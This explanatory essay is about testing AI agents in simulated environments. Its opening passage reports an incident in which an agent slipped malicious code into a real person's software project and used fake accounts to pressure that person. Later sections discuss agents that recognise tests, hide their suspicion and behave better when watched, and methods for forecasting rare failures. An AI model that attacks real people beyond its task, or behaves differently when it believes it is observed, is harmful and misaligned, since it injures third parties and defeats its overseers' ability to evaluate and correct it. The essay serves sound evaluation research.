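Evaluators rarely have a real event to compare with a simulated one. AISI obtained one by accident in July 2026, while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a security exercise. The model had internet access and was asked to retrieve data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, it tried to slip malicious code into a real person's unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure that person. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

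Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. They started the replay just before the model submitted the code and gave the model a summary of its earlier work, as happens in long tasks when the full record no longer fits in a model's input. A simulator then answered the model's commands using information from the original record. They could change the summary and see what difference it made.

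The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's owner was a real person outside the exercise. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16, it continued the attack (which includes preparing for one) in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models they tested also often attacked in situations where the models said an attack would harm a real person. Asking an agent what would be acceptable is therefore a poor substitute for simulating the situation.

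The replay reproduced the main behaviour, which is some evidence that the simulator is realistic enough for studying this incident. But Mythos 5 had already settled on the attack when the replay began, so continuing it was probably the easiest part to reproduce. A harder test would start at the beginning of the exercise and check whether unsanctioned actions occur in about 21 per cent of simulated runs, as they did in the real ones. Even that test would be imprecise, because with 43 runs of each kind, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

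Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios like those of Souly and colleagues. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke attacks and began each one after many failed attempts at the task, so this figure does not estimate how often the model would do so in ordinary use. Small changes in wording can also have a large effect. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked GPT-6 Astra, Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The most serious kind of attack fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

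### Setting limits in advance and changing the simulator

Before looking at a model's results, hydrologists who follow Beven decide how much error they will accept. Evaluators of agents could likewise set a limit in advance on signs that a simulation has failed, such as an agent writing in its reasoning that its tools' replies are fabricated. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra did this in 89 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 per cent and each of the other models in fewer than 10 per cent. If evaluators discarded the results of any model above a limit of 20 per cent, they would lose both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, but at 30 per cent they would lose only GPT-6 Astra. Someone who sets the limit after seeing which models attacked can therefore influence the verdict.

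Tests of AI agents can also use simulators of different origin. In the AISI study, Anthropic's Opus 5 simulated the environment, classified the transcripts, and was one of the models under test. If Opus 5 wrongly predicts how software developers respond to strangers, the error may affect all three roles. Evaluators could repeat the scenarios with a simulator from another company, though models trained on much the same text may still share errors.

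Real software is a more independent alternative. Williams and colleagues let their simulator run some commands in a copy of the project's code, and Souly and colleagues gave theirs a tool for calculating hashes (codes computed from a file's contents). These programs serve the same purpose as a physics-based model, but they cannot predict how a person would respond to the agent.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

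An agent that passes a thousand tests may still fail when millions of people use it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory to estimate this risk before release. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer will show some unwanted behaviour. They can measure a small p by sampling many answers to the same query, or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer directly. They then convert it to a score:

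score = −ln(−ln p)

If the scores have a suitable tail, the highest score among n queries grows in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

highest score ≈ c + d · ln n

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has p = 0.1 per cent and the worst of 1,000 has p = 1 per cent. Then −ln p falls from 6.9 to 4.6, or by a third. If it falls by a third with every further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the worst of 100,000 will have p of about 13 per cent. A developer could predict this without having seen any query that often produces the behaviour.

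Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and compared it with a simpler one, which fits a bell curve to all the scores:

| Forecast | Typical error, extreme value method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 50 times | 250 times |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | 6 to 7 times | 2,000 to 11,000 times |
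| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 20 times | 320 times |

(Converted from average logarithmic errors in Jones and colleagues.)

A few very bad forecasts raise these averages. For the worst query, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The figure was 86 per cent when the researchers used 900 queries to make forecasts for 90,000. The method underestimated the probability in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve. On multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, its forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points. An agent's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in a long task, as the AISI replay showed.

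The method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one large set of generated queries, so their error figures measure how well the method extrapolates to more queries of the same kind, up to about a thousand times as many, but not to different queries. Real queries change, because attackers switch approaches when one fails and people give more capable agents new kinds of work. If a language model writes the test scenarios, the method forecasts the worst scenario that model would write, which may be much milder than the worst one in real use.

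Later work has the same restriction. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory to extend estimates to unseen queries. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) states the distribution of prompts and claims accuracy only for probabilities large enough to check by direct sampling. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model to make its tail risk easier to forecast.

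### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real conversations. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from each group of standard evaluations as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of real conversations. Simulations that began with real conversations were much harder to recognise. On three measures of awareness, their rates were no more than 2.6 times those of real use.

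An agent that recognises a simulation can bias the results in either direction. It may attack more readily than it would in reality because it thinks its victims are simulated, or behave better than usual because it thinks it is being tested for alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5 per cent of runs when it suspects nothing, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80 per cent of simulated runs, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of them.

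Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that suspicion of being tested affected their own results. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often. Evaluators could exclude runs in which an agent mentions suspicion, but an agent may not write down everything it suspects. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2 per cent of runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45 per cent.

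An agent's stated suspicion that it is in a simulation may also be an excuse for its action rather than the cause. GPT-6 Astra sometimes found real faults in the simulation, but it also called a hash synthetic, claiming it had 63 characters when it had the correct 64.

Agents can wrongly believe they are in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the agent writes that nothing is real. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the agent suspects it is being tested.

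More realistic replies may not stop an agent from recognizing that it is being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite countermeasures.

### Other differences from the earth sciences

Evaluators of AI agents have weaker checks on a simulator than climate scientists, who can reject a simulation that creates energy from nothing. Evaluators can require that a deleted file stays deleted and that a hash has the right length, but no comparable law determines how a person will reply to a suspicious message. The owner of a software project might accept malicious code within a minute, reject it or ignore it for a month. A simulator could make all owners too trusting, and these checks would not detect the error because each reply would be possible.

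Evaluators also have little time to build a record. A river may change slowly enough for hydrologists to use decades of measurements, but a new version of an agent can arrive within a few months and behave very differently. In the 100 scenarios, the rate of attempted attacks was 60 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0 for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

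Simulators also change. Souly and colleagues made theirs more realistic after early tests, so a difference between old and new results may come from the simulator instead of the agent. Evaluators can separate the two effects by running the old agent in the new simulator, if they still have access to that agent. They can also replay the same real incidents in every new simulator, which would gradually build a record of how well simulators reproduce known events.

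### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes requiring more than passing tests. It argues that AI systems above some level of risk or capability should meet standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure, and that developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the systems' safety. The proposed guarantee has three parts. A world model, which need not be learned, describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks that the system meets the specification in that world model.

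The obvious objection is that the world model is the hardest part, because the proof covers the real world only as far as the world model is right. In terms of probabilities,

real chance of harm ≤ proved chance of harm + error of the world model

where the error is the most by which the world model can misstate the probability of any set of outcomes. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of harm in a task is at most 1 in a million, but the world model's probabilities could be wrong by 1 in 1,000. The real guarantee is then only about 1 in 1,000. Developers could establish that figure without any proof by running about 3,000 independent real trials without harm, which would give 95 per cent confidence. To get the full benefit of the proof, they would need a world model accurate to about 1 in a million, including in situations that nobody has recorded.

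*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that its lines of research could plausibly produce such guarantees at a feasible cost and keep the resulting systems competitive. It also partly answers the objection by placing the burden of proof on developers. If they cannot justify their world model, they have not shown that the system is safe, and they should hold it back rather than lower the standard. This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to deploy, but it does not make an accurate world model easier to build.

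A guarantee may not need exact predictions if the world model allows for everything that might happen within certain limits, like the worst-case calculation for a car approaching debris. This could work for an agent that only adjusts the temperature of a warehouse, because engineers know the limits of the heaters and can measure how fast the building cools. It is much harder for an agent that writes to strangers. Allowing for every possible reaction would probably rule out sending any message, but a model that left some out could miss the one that causes harm.
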